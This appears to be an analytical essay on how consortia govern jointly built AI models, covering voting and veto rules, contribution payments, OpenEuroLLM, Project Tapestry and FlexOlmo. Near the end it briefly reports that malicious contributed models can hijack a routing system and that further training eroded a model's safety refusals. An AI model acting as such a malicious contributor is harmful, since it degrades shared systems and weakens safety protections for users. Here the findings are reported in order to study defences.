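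Every project relied on contracts, and every working system had one trusted coordinator, usually the member that led the consortium. In larger groups, an "inner circle" of organizations with the most expertise or the most money at stake made the decisions. An interviewee from a health platform said the other members were "just happy to participate". The study quotes no one else on this, and members outside the inner circle might disagree.

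The interviewees also described the imbalance that Buchanan saw in MELLODDY: the members with the least or worst data often stood to gain the most. Organizations with more data consider this unfair. Most groups deal with it by admitting only members of similar size, asking each for a similar amount of data and giving everyone the finished model. This simple rule avoids prolonged bargaining, but it would probably exclude Dale.

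Interviews are a good way to learn why a project stalled or what a hospital's lawyers objected to, details that papers about algorithms rarely mention. They cannot show how common inner circles are, and Kuo and colleagues did not measure what any member gained. Nearly half the interviewees worked for platforms, and they may see more need for a coordinator than their customers do. The finding about small contributors is better supported, because it fits both Buchanan's experience and the diminishing returns in MELLODDY's data.

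### Paying members for what they contribute

A consortium could admit small members and compensate the large ones. To do that it needs a measure of contribution, and the best known is the Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s. Imagine that the members join one at a time, and record how much each improves the model when it arrives. A member's Shapley value is its average improvement over every possible order of arrival:

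Shapley value of member i = (1 ÷ n!) × sum over all orders of [v(earlier members and i) − v(earlier members)]

Here n is the number of members, n! is the number of possible orders, and v is the score of a model trained by the group in brackets. Suppose a large, a medium and a small company, each training alone, would beat a public model by 12, 8 and 4 points. Large and Medium together would beat it by 16, Large and Small by 14, Medium and Small by 12, and all three by 18.

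| Order of arrival | Large adds | Medium adds | Small adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, Medium, Small | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Large, Small, Medium | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Medium, Large, Small | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Medium, Small, Large | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Small, Large, Medium | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Small, Medium, Large | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The values add up to 18, so they divide the whole improvement. If the companies licensed the model for $18 million, they could take $9 million, $6 million and $3 million. If they only use it themselves, Large gains 6 points, going from 12 to 18, while Medium gains 10 and Small gains 14. Small contributes a third as much as Large but gains more than twice as much. A payment from Small to Large worth 4 points would leave all three with a gain of 10. Small would then have a reason to exaggerate how good its own model was, since that would make its gain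 look smaller.

Using the same values as voting weights would be a mistake. With 9, 6 and 3 votes and a rule that more than half must agree, nothing can pass without Large, and Medium and Small have equal power even though Medium contributes more. By the Banzhaf index, Large has 60 percent of the voting power and Medium and Small have 20 percent each.

Cost is another obstacle. Ten members can form 1,023 groups, and calculating each member's contribution exactly requires a model from every group. MELLODDY's final year included 219 training and testing plans, which cost about $5,400 each on average. At that price, 1,023 plans would cost $5.5 million, though models for smaller groups would be cheaper to train. Encryption is also an obstacle, because it hid each company's contribution along with its updates. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that members could calculate their own scores, with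 cryptographic checks to catch false reports.

*2CP* (Cai, Rueckert and Passerat-Palmbach, 2020) proposes a measure that takes less computation and credits each member with the improvement its update brings in every round. For each member, the others train an extra model, and the member left out judges their updates by testing that model on its own data. Four hospitals would need five models, including the real one. In experiments with images of handwritten digits, members with more images earned larger shares, as intended. But members that had given random labels to a modest part of their images could earn more than members whose labels were all correct, so a consortium that paid by this measure could reward careless work.

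This may be why hardly anyone uses these methods. Kuo and colleagues heard of only one real project in which anyone estimated contributions, and a group of academics did so separately from the network. An interviewee from a platform suggested first asking how all members might benefit, and only then whether they need such a precise balance. This is sensible advice for members of similar size.

A member's measured contribution also depends on the cases in the test. If the four hospitals tested their model on a typical mix of patients, only 5 percent of the cases would come from Dale, and its data would seem to add very little. Cai and colleagues let a member's score determine its share of the finished model but not its say in how the group governs it. Hospitals should also keep contribution scores separate from governance, because Dale's claim to a say is based on the harm a late warning would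 do to its patients.

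## European public consortia: ALT-EDIC and OpenEuroLLM

Each drug company in MELLODDY had a private part of the model, so none had to accept another's definitions. Public bodies in Europe are building language models in which every part is shared, and training on more text in one language leaves less room for the others.

ALT-EDIC and OpenEuroLLM have different legal structures. A group of governments set up ALT-EDIC, the Alliance for Language Technologies, as a separate legal person. Universities, computing centres and companies formed OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded project whose partners are bound by contract. OpenEuroLLM offers direct evidence about a shared AI model, although its first official model appeared only in early December 2026 and has not yet been trained in how to behave.

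### ALT-EDIC can own a model

A European digital infrastructure consortium, or EDIC, is a legal form that the EU created in 2022 so that three or more member states could run a digital project together. Eleven countries, including France, Italy and Poland, applied to form one for language technology. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/458* (2024), in the Official Journal of 7 February 2024, set up ALT-EDIC with its seat in Villers-Cotterêts, France. ALT-EDIC can own intellectual property, sign contracts and go to court. A body like this could own the four hospitals' triage model, so Ash would not have to hold it on everyone's behalf.

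The law behind all EDICs, Decision 2022/2481 in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), gives full decision-making power, including over the budget, to an assembly of members. The assembly appoints a director, who runs the consortium and represents it legally. A country gets a vote only if it contributes money or something else of value, but countries that don't contribute can join as observers. Companies and international organisations may become members if the statutes allow it, but the member states must together hold a majority of the votes, regardless of how much other members contribute.

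That majority protects the states only when they vote together. Suppose three states hold 17 percent of the votes each, a company holds the other 49 percent, and a proposal needs more than half. The company can pass a proposal with any one state's vote, while the states can outvote the company only if all three agree. By the Banzhaf index, the company has half the voting power and each state has a sixth. The law allows an EDIC to adopt this arrangement, though careful founders would avoid it.

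Nobody can run this calculation for ALT-EDIC from the published documents. The statutes of every EDIC must set out the members' voting rights, but the Commission has to publish only the parts on name and seat, duration and winding up, liability, and tax. The annex on ALT-EDIC covers only those four subjects, so it does not show whether France has more votes than Latvia or how many countries it takes to block a budget. The law does require the assembly to publish its decisions within 15 days.

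The European Commission takes part in the assembly's discussions but has no vote. It can veto decisions that concern only actions that a centrally managed EU programme helps to fund. If the members change their voting rights, it has 60 days to object, but it must explain how the change breaks the law. The Commission could not use either power to veto a model's behaviour simply because it disliked the model, unless the model was one of those EU-funded actions.

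A country can send organizations other than a ministry to the assembly. CNR-ILC's *ALT-EDIC* reports that three research and computing bodies represent Italy, and that Fabio Pianesi of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, one of the three, became the assembly's chair in June 2026. Another, CINECA, is also a partner in OpenEuroLLM and hosts the supercomputer that trained that project's first model. Such overlaps bring expertise into the assembly, but they also mean a member can judge projects in which it has a stake.

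### What the members risk and what they get back

ALT-EDIC is liable for its own debts and has to carry insurance. The EU owes nothing, and each member can lose at most what it has contributed, which makes joining fairly safe for a small country. If a court awarded damages against ALT-EDIC over a model, the award would presumably be one of those debts, and the injured person could collect only from the consortium and its insurer. The amount of insurance would therefore matter more to that person, but the published articles leave it open. These liability rules are separate from the question of who counts as the model's provider under the EU AI Act.

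The members can also dissolve the consortium. Whatever remains after it pays its debts goes to them in proportion to their total annual contributions, or to another organization that continues the work. If three members had paid in €6 million, €3 million and €1 million, and €2 million was left, they would get €1.2 million, €600,000 and €200,000. Money and buildings can be divided this way, but a model's parameters can be copied, so every member could take the whole model. The members would then have to settle who may license it, update it or keep using its name.

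The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025) set up the EDIC for digital commons, whose clauses on liability and winding up are nearly identical to ALT-EDIC's. These clauses look like standard terms, and ALT-EDIC's founders probably did not write them with language models in mind.

### OpenEuroLLM and its shortage of computing power

OpenEuroLLM has 20 partners, according to OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026). Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and the company AMD Silo AI co-leads it. ALT-EDIC, the governments' consortium, is one of the partners. The EU is contributing €20.65 million, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*, and the partners must raise the rest, partly from national agencies.

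Computing power has been harder to secure than the grant. In *OpenEuroLLM*, a talk to European infrastructure planners, Hajič (2025) reported that the project had been awarded 3 million hours of processor time on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, for May to November 2025. It was also awarded 1.5 million hours on LUMI, in Finland. The partners later trained their first official model on 1,024 of Leonardo's processors at once. At that rate, 3 million hours would last about four months.

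In the first year, the partners worked mostly with small models of 2 billion parameters, using them to compare languages and test different mixtures of training text. They also built a shared catalogue of training data and helped create artificial text for languages that have too little real text. By March 2026 they had secured time on four supercomputers for the rest of the project, but Hajič still described getting enough computing for the final models as a significant challenge.

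The shortage of computing power affects governance as well as the timetable. Partners that disagree about the training data could train two large models and compare them if they had enough computing power, but when there is enough for only one, they have to settle the disagreement before training. The bodies that allocate supercomputer time also influence how large the model can be, although they do not choose its norms.

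The first official model, Prelude, has 9 billion parameters. It came out about four months after the date that the project's schedule, *OELLM's Deliverables*, set for first models. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* reports that the model is broadly competitive in English with other fully open models of similar size and consistently among the strongest open models tested on multilingual benchmarks. The partners have released the parameters, code, training records and most of the training data under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. OpenEuroLLM has started work on a 32-billion-parameter model.

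### Who decides on data, safety and release

About 80 percent of Prelude's training text is English, mathematics and code. The remaining 20 percent is spread across more than 30 other languages, averaging about 0.6 percent each. This split is probably the project's most consequential choice so far, because its purpose is to serve Europe's languages.

Hajič said that experiments would determine the mixture, and the partners trained a series of small models for that purpose. Experiments can show how much more Finnish text improves the model's Finnish and weakens its English, but not how much English to give up. Somebody has to decide that by choosing a target, such as the average score across languages or the score of the worst-served language. Members face the same choice between an average and a minimum when they combine feedback. No published document from the project names the body that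 chooses the target.

Prelude has had no safety filtering, and its safety tuning is still to come. It only continues a text and never refuses a request, and OpenEuroLLM warns against using it as a chatbot in its present state. The partners promised a version with further training within weeks. They will then have to decide what the model should refuse and in which languages raters should judge it. The published plans describe these later models as a way to test how usable the original models are, and do not explain who will write the norms.

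According to Hajič's slides, models are "released based on evaluation results", but the slides don't give a pass mark or name who applies it. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen leads the evaluation work and helps decide what the tests measure, which gives it at least some informal influence over release.

The project has an advisory board, the Open Strategic Partnership Board, which includes open-source developers, legal experts and language-model specialists, some from outside the EU. Ramírez Sánchez (2025), in *Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy*, describes it as a way to keep the models open and adaptable to the needs of industry and public services. The report that collects the board's advice is due on 31 January 2028, the same day as the final models, which is too late for the report to change them. The board can give advice earlier, and the partners may take it into account,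 but they have published no rule requiring them to respond.

This arrangement is not unusual. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. Governance ranged from central control by one company to loose groups of volunteers. Collaboration tended to involve a few selected participants early on and to widen after release. Outsiders therefore often join after the training data is fixed, although they can still retrain the model to behave differently. Because the researchers interviewed only developers, and little more than one per project, the study is better evidence of how varied these arrangements are than of which ones work. A language community that a project left out might describe that project differently.

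The same study describes BigScience, an earlier project with wider participation from the start. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, coordinated this workshop with French government support, and more than 1,000 contributors from 250 organizations built a model called BLOOM. OpenEuroLLM has far fewer participants, which should make decisions easier, but its partners must also answer to a funder for a list of promised results.

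The EU's next large project is led by a company, Domyn of Italy. In June 2026 the European Commission chose Domyn's consortium, EUROPA, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* (2026) reports the choice but does not mention voting rules, vetoes or how the members divide responsibility. Training a second version of a model that size to satisfy one member would be very expensive, so it would help to publish those rules before training begins.

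### The veto in the standard research contract

Partners in EU research projects usually have to sign a consortium agreement, and a widely used model is DESCA, the Development of Simplified Consortium Agreement. DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024) is meant for the EU's main research programme, but OpenEuroLLM is funded by a different programme, Digital Europe. A variant of DESCA would still be a natural choice for OpenEuroLLM because one of its partners, the German research organization Fraunhofer, helps coordinate DESCA's drafting, according to the Czech Academy of Sciences' *DESCA Model Consortium Agreement updated* (2026). OpenEuroLLM has not published its agreement, and there is no public evidence that the partners used DESCA. ALT-EDIC has its own statutes and does not need such a contract to govern its members.

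In DESCA's version for small and medium-sized projects, every partner has one vote in a general assembly. Two-thirds of the partners must attend, and a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast. In a project with 20 partners, 14 must attend, and if all 14 vote, 10 votes are enough to pass a decision. The coordinator can also put a proposal to the partners in writing, in which case 51 percent of all partners (11 out of 20) must agree.

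A partner that loses the vote may still veto the decision if it acts in time and shows that the decision would severely harm its work, schedule, budget, legal position, intellectual property or another interest that the agreement would recognise as legitimate.

| How the decision came up | When a partner can veto it |
|---|---|
| On the original agenda | During the meeting only |
| Added to the agenda later | During the meeting, or within 15 days of receiving the draft minutes |
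| Voted on in writing | Within 15 days of receiving the result |

The deadlines are sensible because they give partners time to prepare and stop anyone from reopening a decision months later. The chair must send the agenda 14 days before an ordinary meeting, so partners can consult their lawyers about it. A partner cannot veto a finding that it has broken the agreement or, if the assembly declares it in default, its own removal. A partner that asks to leave cannot veto the decisions about its departure.

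After a veto, the partners must "make every effort" to resolve the matter to everyone's general satisfaction. The clause sets no deadline and has no provision for what happens if they fail. A partner can take the dispute to the settlement procedure elsewhere in the agreement, where someone might have to decide whether the harm was severe. The decision, or the disputed part of it, stays blocked until the dispute is resolved.

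Under these rules, three of the four hospitals could pass a new emergency threshold. If Ash, Birch and Cedar agreed on one that was too high for Dale, Dale could argue that late warnings would expose it to lawsuits. If Birch, Cedar and Dale agreed on a low threshold, Ash could argue that extra patients would overwhelm its emergency department. Both arguments fit the listed grounds fairly well, so each hospital could block the other's preferred threshold.

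The grounds for a veto favour some objections over others because they concern harm to the partner itself, starting with its work, time and costs. Suppose a majority wants to postpone a release by a month for more safety tests. A company that has promised the model to customers could veto the delay by pointing to its costs. A university that thinks the model will mislead the public would have a weaker case against the release, because it would have to argue that protecting the public is one of its own legitimate interests. A consortium that borrows this clause for an AI model should add harm to users as a ground, or exempt decisions to delay a release from the veto.

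It would also have to add decisions about the model itself. DESCA lists the assembly's decisions, which include changes to the work plan and budget, the entry and exit of partners, and breaches of the agreement. Training data, safety norms and release are not on the list. The assembly could probably still decide them, because it may take up matters on its own initiative, but a partner in charge of one of these tasks could equally argue that the decision was its own to make.

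Responsibility for harm is also more divided than in an EDIC. Under DESCA, each partner is solely liable for damage to outsiders from its own work or its own use of the results. Between partners, liability is normally capped at one or two times a partner's share of the project's costs, except for deliberate acts and gross negligence. Because the partners have no common legal person or common fund, someone harmed by a jointly trained model would first have to find out whose work caused the harm. That may be impossible if one partner's data and another's tuning caused it together.

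### Scharpf's joint-decision trap

Vetoes let members block decisions they cannot accept, but they can also preserve decisions that hardly anyone still wants. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf made this argument in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988). He was trying to explain why Germany's federal and state governments continued jointly planned and funded programmes that were plainly working badly, and why the European Community did the same with its expensive farm policy.

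Scharpf's two conditions are that the central body's decisions depend directly on the agreement of the member governments, and that this agreement has to be unanimous or nearly so. The damage depends on what happens when the members fail to agree. If they are considering a new programme, it doesn't start, and nobody is worse off than before. If the programme already exists, it continues, even when circumstances have changed and most members would now choose something else. A member that benefits from the old policy can block changes to it, and can also block changes to the voting rule.

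Members can sometimes avoid this trap. Scharpf himself thought unanimity could work well when members looked for the best common solution, and that the trap arose when each bargained for its own share. B. Guy Peters, an American political scientist, argued in 1997 that the European institutions often escaped it because specialists in the same field met repeatedly and could trade concessions over time. EU governments also moved many subjects to majority voting, which removes the second condition. A member can sometimes be paid to give up its veto, though this is easier when the dispute is over farm subsidies than over medical advice.

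ALT-EDIC's voting majorities are unpublished, so we can't tell whether it meets the second condition, though the EDIC law does not require unanimity. A project using DESCA would meet it only in part, because a partner can still veto a decision if it has a reason. OpenEuroLLM's final models are due in January 2028. If its partners are still arguing by then, all of them, including the one that cast the veto, will have little to show the EU for its €20.65 million. That deadline also makes an endless dispute unlikely, though the partners could still settle on a bad compromise.

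OpenEuroLLM's open licence weakens the trap further, at least for the model's behaviour. A partner that dislikes the safety tuning can take the original model and tune its own version, which takes far less computing than training a model from nothing. The mixture of languages is harder to change. If Finnish has too small a share of the training text, a Finnish university can add more later, but it cannot repeat a run that occupied 1,024 processors. A veto over the data for a large training run is therefore much more powerful than a veto over the tuning that follows, so the hardest bargaining will probably come before the run starts.

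The four hospitals would be more exposed to deadlock, because their model has no end date and their patients need it to give consistent advice, so each hospital cannot go its own way. They could keep the veto but let an outside panel choose a threshold if they have not agreed within 60 days. Or they could have every threshold expire after a year, as the lung network's emergency change does unless its board adopts it permanently. An expiry date would stop Ash from keeping an old threshold just by refusing to discuss it, but the hospitals would still have to agree on what happens when it expires. Switching the model off would be hardest on Cedar, where many patients have no regular doctor to ask instead.

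## Shared models with separable parts: Project Tapestry and FlexOlmo

OpenEuroLLM's licence allows dissatisfied partners to make their own versions of the model, while Project Tapestry, which began in April 2026, plans for local versions from the start. Its members build one base model together, and each then adapts it to its own laws and values. They don't have to agree on how every local version behaves, so they have less to vote on. The four hospitals could similarly train a common model of symptoms and diseases and let each hospital set its own emergency threshold. The drawback is that a patient who consulted both Ash's website and Dale's could get different advice about the same pain.

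FlexOlmo, a 2025 design from the Allen Institute for AI, divides the model into modules. Each contributor trains a separate module and can later withdraw it. Both projects offer direct but still limited evidence about shared AI models, because Tapestry has published only a first trial and a single research team trained all of FlexOlmo's modules.

### One base, many local versions

The AI Alliance, which runs Tapestry, is a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organizations. Its chairman works at IBM, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun is its chief science adviser. About 30 people met in Paris in May 2026 to plan the project. They settled on a form of federated learning with an added review, according to the AI Alliance's *A report from the first Project Tapestry planning workshop in Paris* (2026). Each member sends reviewers its update, which is the difference between its parameters and the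 base model's, and a central coordinator merges only the updates the reviewers accept.

Each member can also tune its copy for local use and keep the result. Christopher Nguyễn, the project's chief architect, calls this arrangement "N+1", meaning N local models and one base model.

The members would be few and large, such as national laboratories. A reference document from the AI Alliance (2026) specifies that members train for hundreds or thousands of steps between merges, so that they can send updates over the public internet. *Consortium Training* (Wampler, 2026) describes a design with tens of members around one central node.

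Nguyễn's main concern is what he calls capture. He wants both the architecture and the contracts to guarantee that no member loses access because another organization has changed its strategy. Dean Wampler, an IBM engineer who helps lead the design, proposed keeping a history of every contribution, with the ability to roll back any single one. He also suggested giving some people the right to review updates, like the maintainers of open-source software.

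### The first trial

The first trial ended on 1 September 2026. According to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), it linked four sites: BharatGen, an Indian AI developer; Monash University in Australia; and sites in Sydney and Virginia. The sites exchanged parameters but no training data.

With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of merges made the sites' result about a third worse, probably because their copies of the model drifted further apart between merges. This is a single comparison at a small scale, so the effect could be quite different for a larger model.

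Unequal hardware also affected how much the sites learned from each other. The Indian site had more processors and a better network than the Australian one, and it finished its data first, having merged only a couple of its partner's updates. Apheris avoids this by making every drug company wait for the slowest. In Tapestry, a site waits for another only up to a set limit, and if its partner disconnects, it continues with the last update it received. This keeps the computers busy, but it can reduce a slow member's influence. A consortium should therefore negotiate the waiting limit along with the aggregation rule. AI Alliance's *Base Model Training Work Group*, the charter of the group in charge of the base, lists among its open questions how often members should contribute and who decides.

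The most awkward finding was that training the local versions further on text about a culture changed how they answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how they behaved in open-ended use. A hospital could have the same problem. If Dale trained its version on rural medicine, the model might answer with a firm yes when asked whether rural patients should seek help early, but still tell a farmer with chest pain to wait and see how he feels in the morning.

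This finding may come from a June experiment on the project's GitHub page. In *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot*, a contributor called jneums (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on Arabic Wikipedia, one on articles about subjects such as law, religion and family, and another on articles about neutral subjects such as weather and sport. Both then answered questions in Arabic based on the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, and jneums measured how far each had moved toward Egypt's position.

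The results varied considerably from run to run. In the fifth of 11 runs, the cultural articles seemed to have a clear effect, but the effect disappeared in the sixth, when jneums downloaded a fresh set of articles. The last run used four different samples of the articles and a version of Qwen without safety training. The cultural copy ended up 0.051 closer to Egypt than the neutral copy, with a standard deviation of 0.017 across the samples. But it had moved only 0.039 from its own starting point, short of the 0.05 pass mark jneums had set in advance.

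The behaviour results also varied between runs. In the fifth run, no copy changed how it responded to open-ended scenarios, but in part of the tenth, behaviour moved toward Egypt's position. The gap between survey answers and behaviour may therefore depend on the model and the method. Training on people's ratings of actual answers might change behaviour more than training on articles does, because it rewards the behaviour directly.

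The next stage, planned for September to November 2026, was meant to add more sites, study how often to merge when computers are unequal, and close the gap between answers and behaviour. At the end of November, the project's page still showed no results from this stage.

### Whether local values reach the base

At the launch, the AI Alliance promised that members' choices about values "never leak into the shared global base". It also said that the technical protocol could enforce this without depending on anyone's goodwill. The promise refers to fine-tuning, training from feedback and similar methods that members apply to their local versions. In that narrow sense, members could keep it by saving a copy of the model before they start tuning:

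sent to the base = (parameters after training on local data) − (parameters of the base)

kept at home = (parameters after tuning) − (parameters after training on local data)

But local data contains values too. If Ash trains the model on its records, the model learns which patients Ash's doctors sent to the emergency department and which they told to wait. The update then includes Ash's threshold, even if Ash has not tuned anything. A country's newspapers and court rulings would have a similar effect.

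The Egyptian experiment supports this objection. Training on ordinary articles seems to have shifted the model's survey answers slightly, even though nobody rated its answers or wrote rules for it. Tapestry's members are supposed to do the same kind of training and send the results back. Merging many members' updates would dilute each one's influence, but it could also blur the differences between cultures. jneums wrote a test for this but reported results only on a toy model, so the size of either effect in a real base model is unknown.

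The software also has no obvious way to detect which stage of training produced an update. If a member sent its tuned parameters, by mistake or on purpose, the coordinator would receive a list of numbers in the same format as any other update.

Some of this influence may be welcome. Members want a base with more knowledge of Vietnam or Egypt than existing models have, and a model can hardly learn a country's customs without picking up some of its attitudes. But members then can't treat the base as neutral. They will have to negotiate whose data goes into it and how much weight each update gets, much as OpenEuroLLM's partners have to choose a mixture of languages.

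### Who reviews the updates

Tapestry's reviewers can't read millions of altered parameters the way a software maintainer reads a proposed code change line by line, so they will have to test the resulting model. They will need to observe it in open-ended conversations, since the trial suggests that a survey alone could mislead them.

The project has built a small prototype of an automatic reviewer. AI Alliance's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC* describes a coordinator that rejects updates below a minimum quality and caps each member's influence. Both rules are sensible, but their details could favour some members. If the quality test is mostly in English, it might reject an update that greatly improves the model's Vietnamese but slightly weakens its English. A cap on each member also does little to limit a government that controls three of them. The prototype uses a tiny model, and its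 developers don't present it as a governance system for real use.

The people who will make these decisions are harder to identify. At the launch, the AI Alliance announced that a board of representatives from major contributing organizations would govern Tapestry. Dale would probably not qualify for a seat. Under the AI Alliance's general rules, which are older than Tapestry, its boards usually leave daily project decisions to project leaders, so those leaders or people they appoint would probably decide on individual updates. The same rules require every project to disclose who its leaders are and how they make decisions, so members could at least see who had rejected their work.

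Much of this is unfinished. AI Alliance's *Tapestry Repo Guide* describes a folder of governance designs, including a principle against capture, and instructs contributors to treat those documents as constraints on the software. A provisional work group is responsible for turning such principles into procedures. The base model group's charter also leaves open how to weight contributions so that nobody can use the formula to gain control.

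Review can also conflict with secrecy. According to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, the project's security group is considering encryption like MELLODDY's, which reveals only the total of the members' updates. But a reviewer who sees only the total can't reject one member's update. The group is also considering trusted execution, in which protected hardware would process an update without showing it to the people who run the computer. That might allow automatic tests on secret updates, but a reviewer would have little to examine if a test gave a strange result.

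### Why rolling back a contribution is difficult

Removing one member's updates from the base takes more than subtracting them. Suppose two members, Ash and Dale, train a single parameter that starts at 0. Ash's data pulls it toward 8 and Dale's toward 0. In each round, each member moves the parameter halfway to its own target, and the coordinator averages the two changes.

| Round | Starting value | Ash's change | Dale's change | New value |
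|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | +4 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | +3 | −1 | 3 |

Ash then leaves. Its changes counted for half, so it added 2 in the first round and 1.5 in the second. Subtracting its total of 3.5 from 3 gives −0.5, but if Ash had never taken part, the parameter would have stayed at 0. The results differ because Dale's second update partly corrected for Ash's first, and subtracting Ash's changes leaves that correction in place.

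The error would probably be small for a recent update. For an old one, the only exact fix is to return to the version before it and repeat all the later training. A full history makes that possible, but the remaining members have to pay for the computing again. Hector Liu, who works on open models at a university in Abu Dhabi, told the Paris workshop that developers also need records connecting each version of a model to its training data. Without them, a government that wants its data removed could not tell which versions the data had affected.

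### FlexOlmo keeps contributions apart

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, avoid this problem by never merging the contributions. Their model is a mixture of experts, a common design in which some layers contain several alternative modules and a small component called a router chooses which of them to use. Developers normally train all the modules together. With FlexOlmo, contributors train theirs separately:

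1. A developer trains an ordinary model on public text and gives every contributor the same copy.
2. Each contributor duplicates part of that model to make its own module and trains the duplicate on its private data. The public model stays frozen and runs alongside, so the new module learns to work with it.
3. The contributor converts its documents into lists of numbers that represent their subjects and averages them. The average gives the router a starting point for recognizing that contributor's kind of text.
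4. The developer adds all the finished modules to the public model and gives the router one entry for each.
5. When somebody uses the model, the router compares each fragment of text with the entries, selects the modules that match best and blends their outputs.

Contributors don't have to train at the same time or know about each other, because every module is trained to work with the same frozen model. A hospital that trains its module slowly would therefore not delay the others.

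The researchers tested the design with public text and seven specialised collections: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. On 31 tasks, the combined model scored on average 41 percent higher than the public model alone, comparable to a rise from 30 points to 42. It beat earlier ways of merging separately trained models by about 10 percent. It also did better than a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data at once with the same amount of computing.

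The separate modules increase the computation needed to run the model. The full version has 37 billion parameters and uses about 20 billion of them for each fragment of text, while the public model it started from has about 7 billion. Members also have to share their modules, which someone could probe for private data. In the researchers' test, an attacker could recover about 0.7 percent of the training text it targeted. A newspaper might accept that risk for its archive, but a hospital probably could not for patient records. Contributors can reduce the risk with training methods that limit how much any one document affects the module, though this usually lowers quality somewhat.

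### What leaving costs the others

The operator can remove a contributor from FlexOlmo by deleting the contributor's module and its entry in the router, without retraining anything. Removing the news module in a test made the model worse at news tasks and left it about as good at most others. Epic's customers, whose records stay in Cosmos, cannot remove their contributions this way.

An exit can still change the model's behaviour for everyone who stays. Suppose the hospitals build a model of this kind that blends the two best-matching modules for each fragment of text. In a simplified version of the router, a module's share of the result is

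share = exp(its score) ÷ (sum of exp(score) for the two chosen modules)

For a question about chest pain, Ash's module scores 2.0, Dale's 1.0 and the public model 0.5, with the others lower. Ash's module then supplies 73 percent of the result and Dale's 27 percent. If Ash leaves, the router uses Dale's module and the public model, and Dale's share rises to 62 percent. The model may start sending patients to the emergency department earlier, although Birch and Cedar never agreed to that. A consortium should test the model again after every exit and decide whether the changed model needs a new vote.

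The right to leave also gives some members more bargaining power than others. If only Ash's module is good at emergencies, Ash can threaten to withdraw it after every lost vote, which comes close to a veto. Losing Dale's module would hurt the others much less. The consortium could ask Ash for a notice period long enough to train a replacement.

A member can fully withdraw its contribution only while the modules stay separate. If the members later tune the combined model together, perhaps to make it safer, the other modules may adapt to one that is later removed. Deleting a module also doesn't affect copies that others have already downloaded. The researchers faced none of these disputes because they chose the data and trained every module themselves.

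### Sixty-one models from academic labs

In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined models from real outside contributors. Two members of the team had also worked on FlexOlmo. The team wrote to 236 researchers around the world and received 61 models that academic labs had already trained. They kept the 32 that did best in preliminary tests and combined them in 14 ways. Some methods choose one model for each question, some let the models revise each other's answers, and some merge the models' parameters.

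The best combinations beat Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with more than twice as many parameters as the 32 models put together, by 17 percent on average. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, as do many of the contributed models, so the result supports combining models of the same generation but doesn't show how the combinations would compare with today's best models. On a test of recognizing which values matter in a situation, one combination scored 77 percent, and the large single models scored between 54 and 56 percent. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 50.5 percent.

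Much of the gain came from variety among the models. Feng and colleagues compared groups of eight models and found that a group with one model from each of eight institutions did 18 percent better than a group of eight from the University of Washington. They also found no consistent relation between how well a model did alone and how much it added to a group. This suggests that the many consortia that admit only members with a similar amount to offer may be turning away useful ones. Dale's model might look weak by itself and still add something the other three lack.

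Contributors also seemed to benefit from the combined system. Thirty paid judges compared its answers with those of contributors' own models, without knowing which was which. They preferred the combined system in 71 percent of comparisons and the contributor's model in 11 percent, and the rest were ties.

Open participation also brings risks. When two of eight models were malicious, a system that chose one model for each question lost up to 73 percent of its accuracy, because it sent most questions to a malicious model. Someone could also take over such a system by submitting many copies of one model. Methods that combined all the models' work resisted both attacks better. A consortium of four hospitals that know each other is less exposed than a project open to anyone, but one hospital's module could still be accidentally faulty.

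Feng and colleagues argue that contributors keep some leverage because they can withdraw a model, and the operator can then rebuild the system without it. But the study's three most successful methods all used the deepest form of collaboration, in which the models' parameters change as they work together. This form is also the hardest to undo, because the remaining models would keep what they had learned from a withdrawn model unless the operator started again from the originals.

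The study states that "our work does not implement collective governance." The researchers selected the models, chose the tests and ran every system themselves. Each lab took part by agreeing to the use of a model it had already released. The researchers suggest that each contributed model could one day rank the options in a decision, with the Borda rule combining the rankings. That might work for choosing between two answers to a patient, but it seems a poor way to decide who may use the system, since a model trained to solve equations has no particular claim to represent its lab on that question.

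### What members can't decide alone

Local versions work best when the effects of a choice stay with the member that makes it. Dale's emergency threshold mostly affects Dale's patients. But each hospital's choice about whether the model should explain how to poison someone affects people everywhere. Suppose three local versions refuse 99 percent of such requests and the fourth refuses 60 percent. Anyone determined enough will end up using the fourth, so the other three offer little protection.

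A local version can also become less safe without anyone intending it. In one of the Egyptian runs, jneums took a version of Qwen that already had safety training and trained it further on the cultural articles. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100 to 88 percent, a larger drop than the experiment's limit allowed. jneums later attributed the drop to the erosion of the earlier safety training rather than to the articles' content. A hospital that added harmless local knowledge could weaken its model's safety training in the same way without noticing.

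Members therefore need shared minimum safety norms that every local version has to meet, a test of each version after tuning, and a penalty for failing. Tapestry has a provisional work group to define what evidence members must produce before anyone accepts that their model is safe. But the AI Alliance normally releases its own models under a licence that lets anyone change them, so it could not easily take the base model away from a member that fails. It could refuse to certify the local version, but that would matter only if hospitals, governments or their insurers insisted on certification.

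FlexOlmo's router blends the public model's output with those of the added modules, so building the floor into the public model alone would not be enough. The consortium would have to test the whole combination whenever a module was added or removed.

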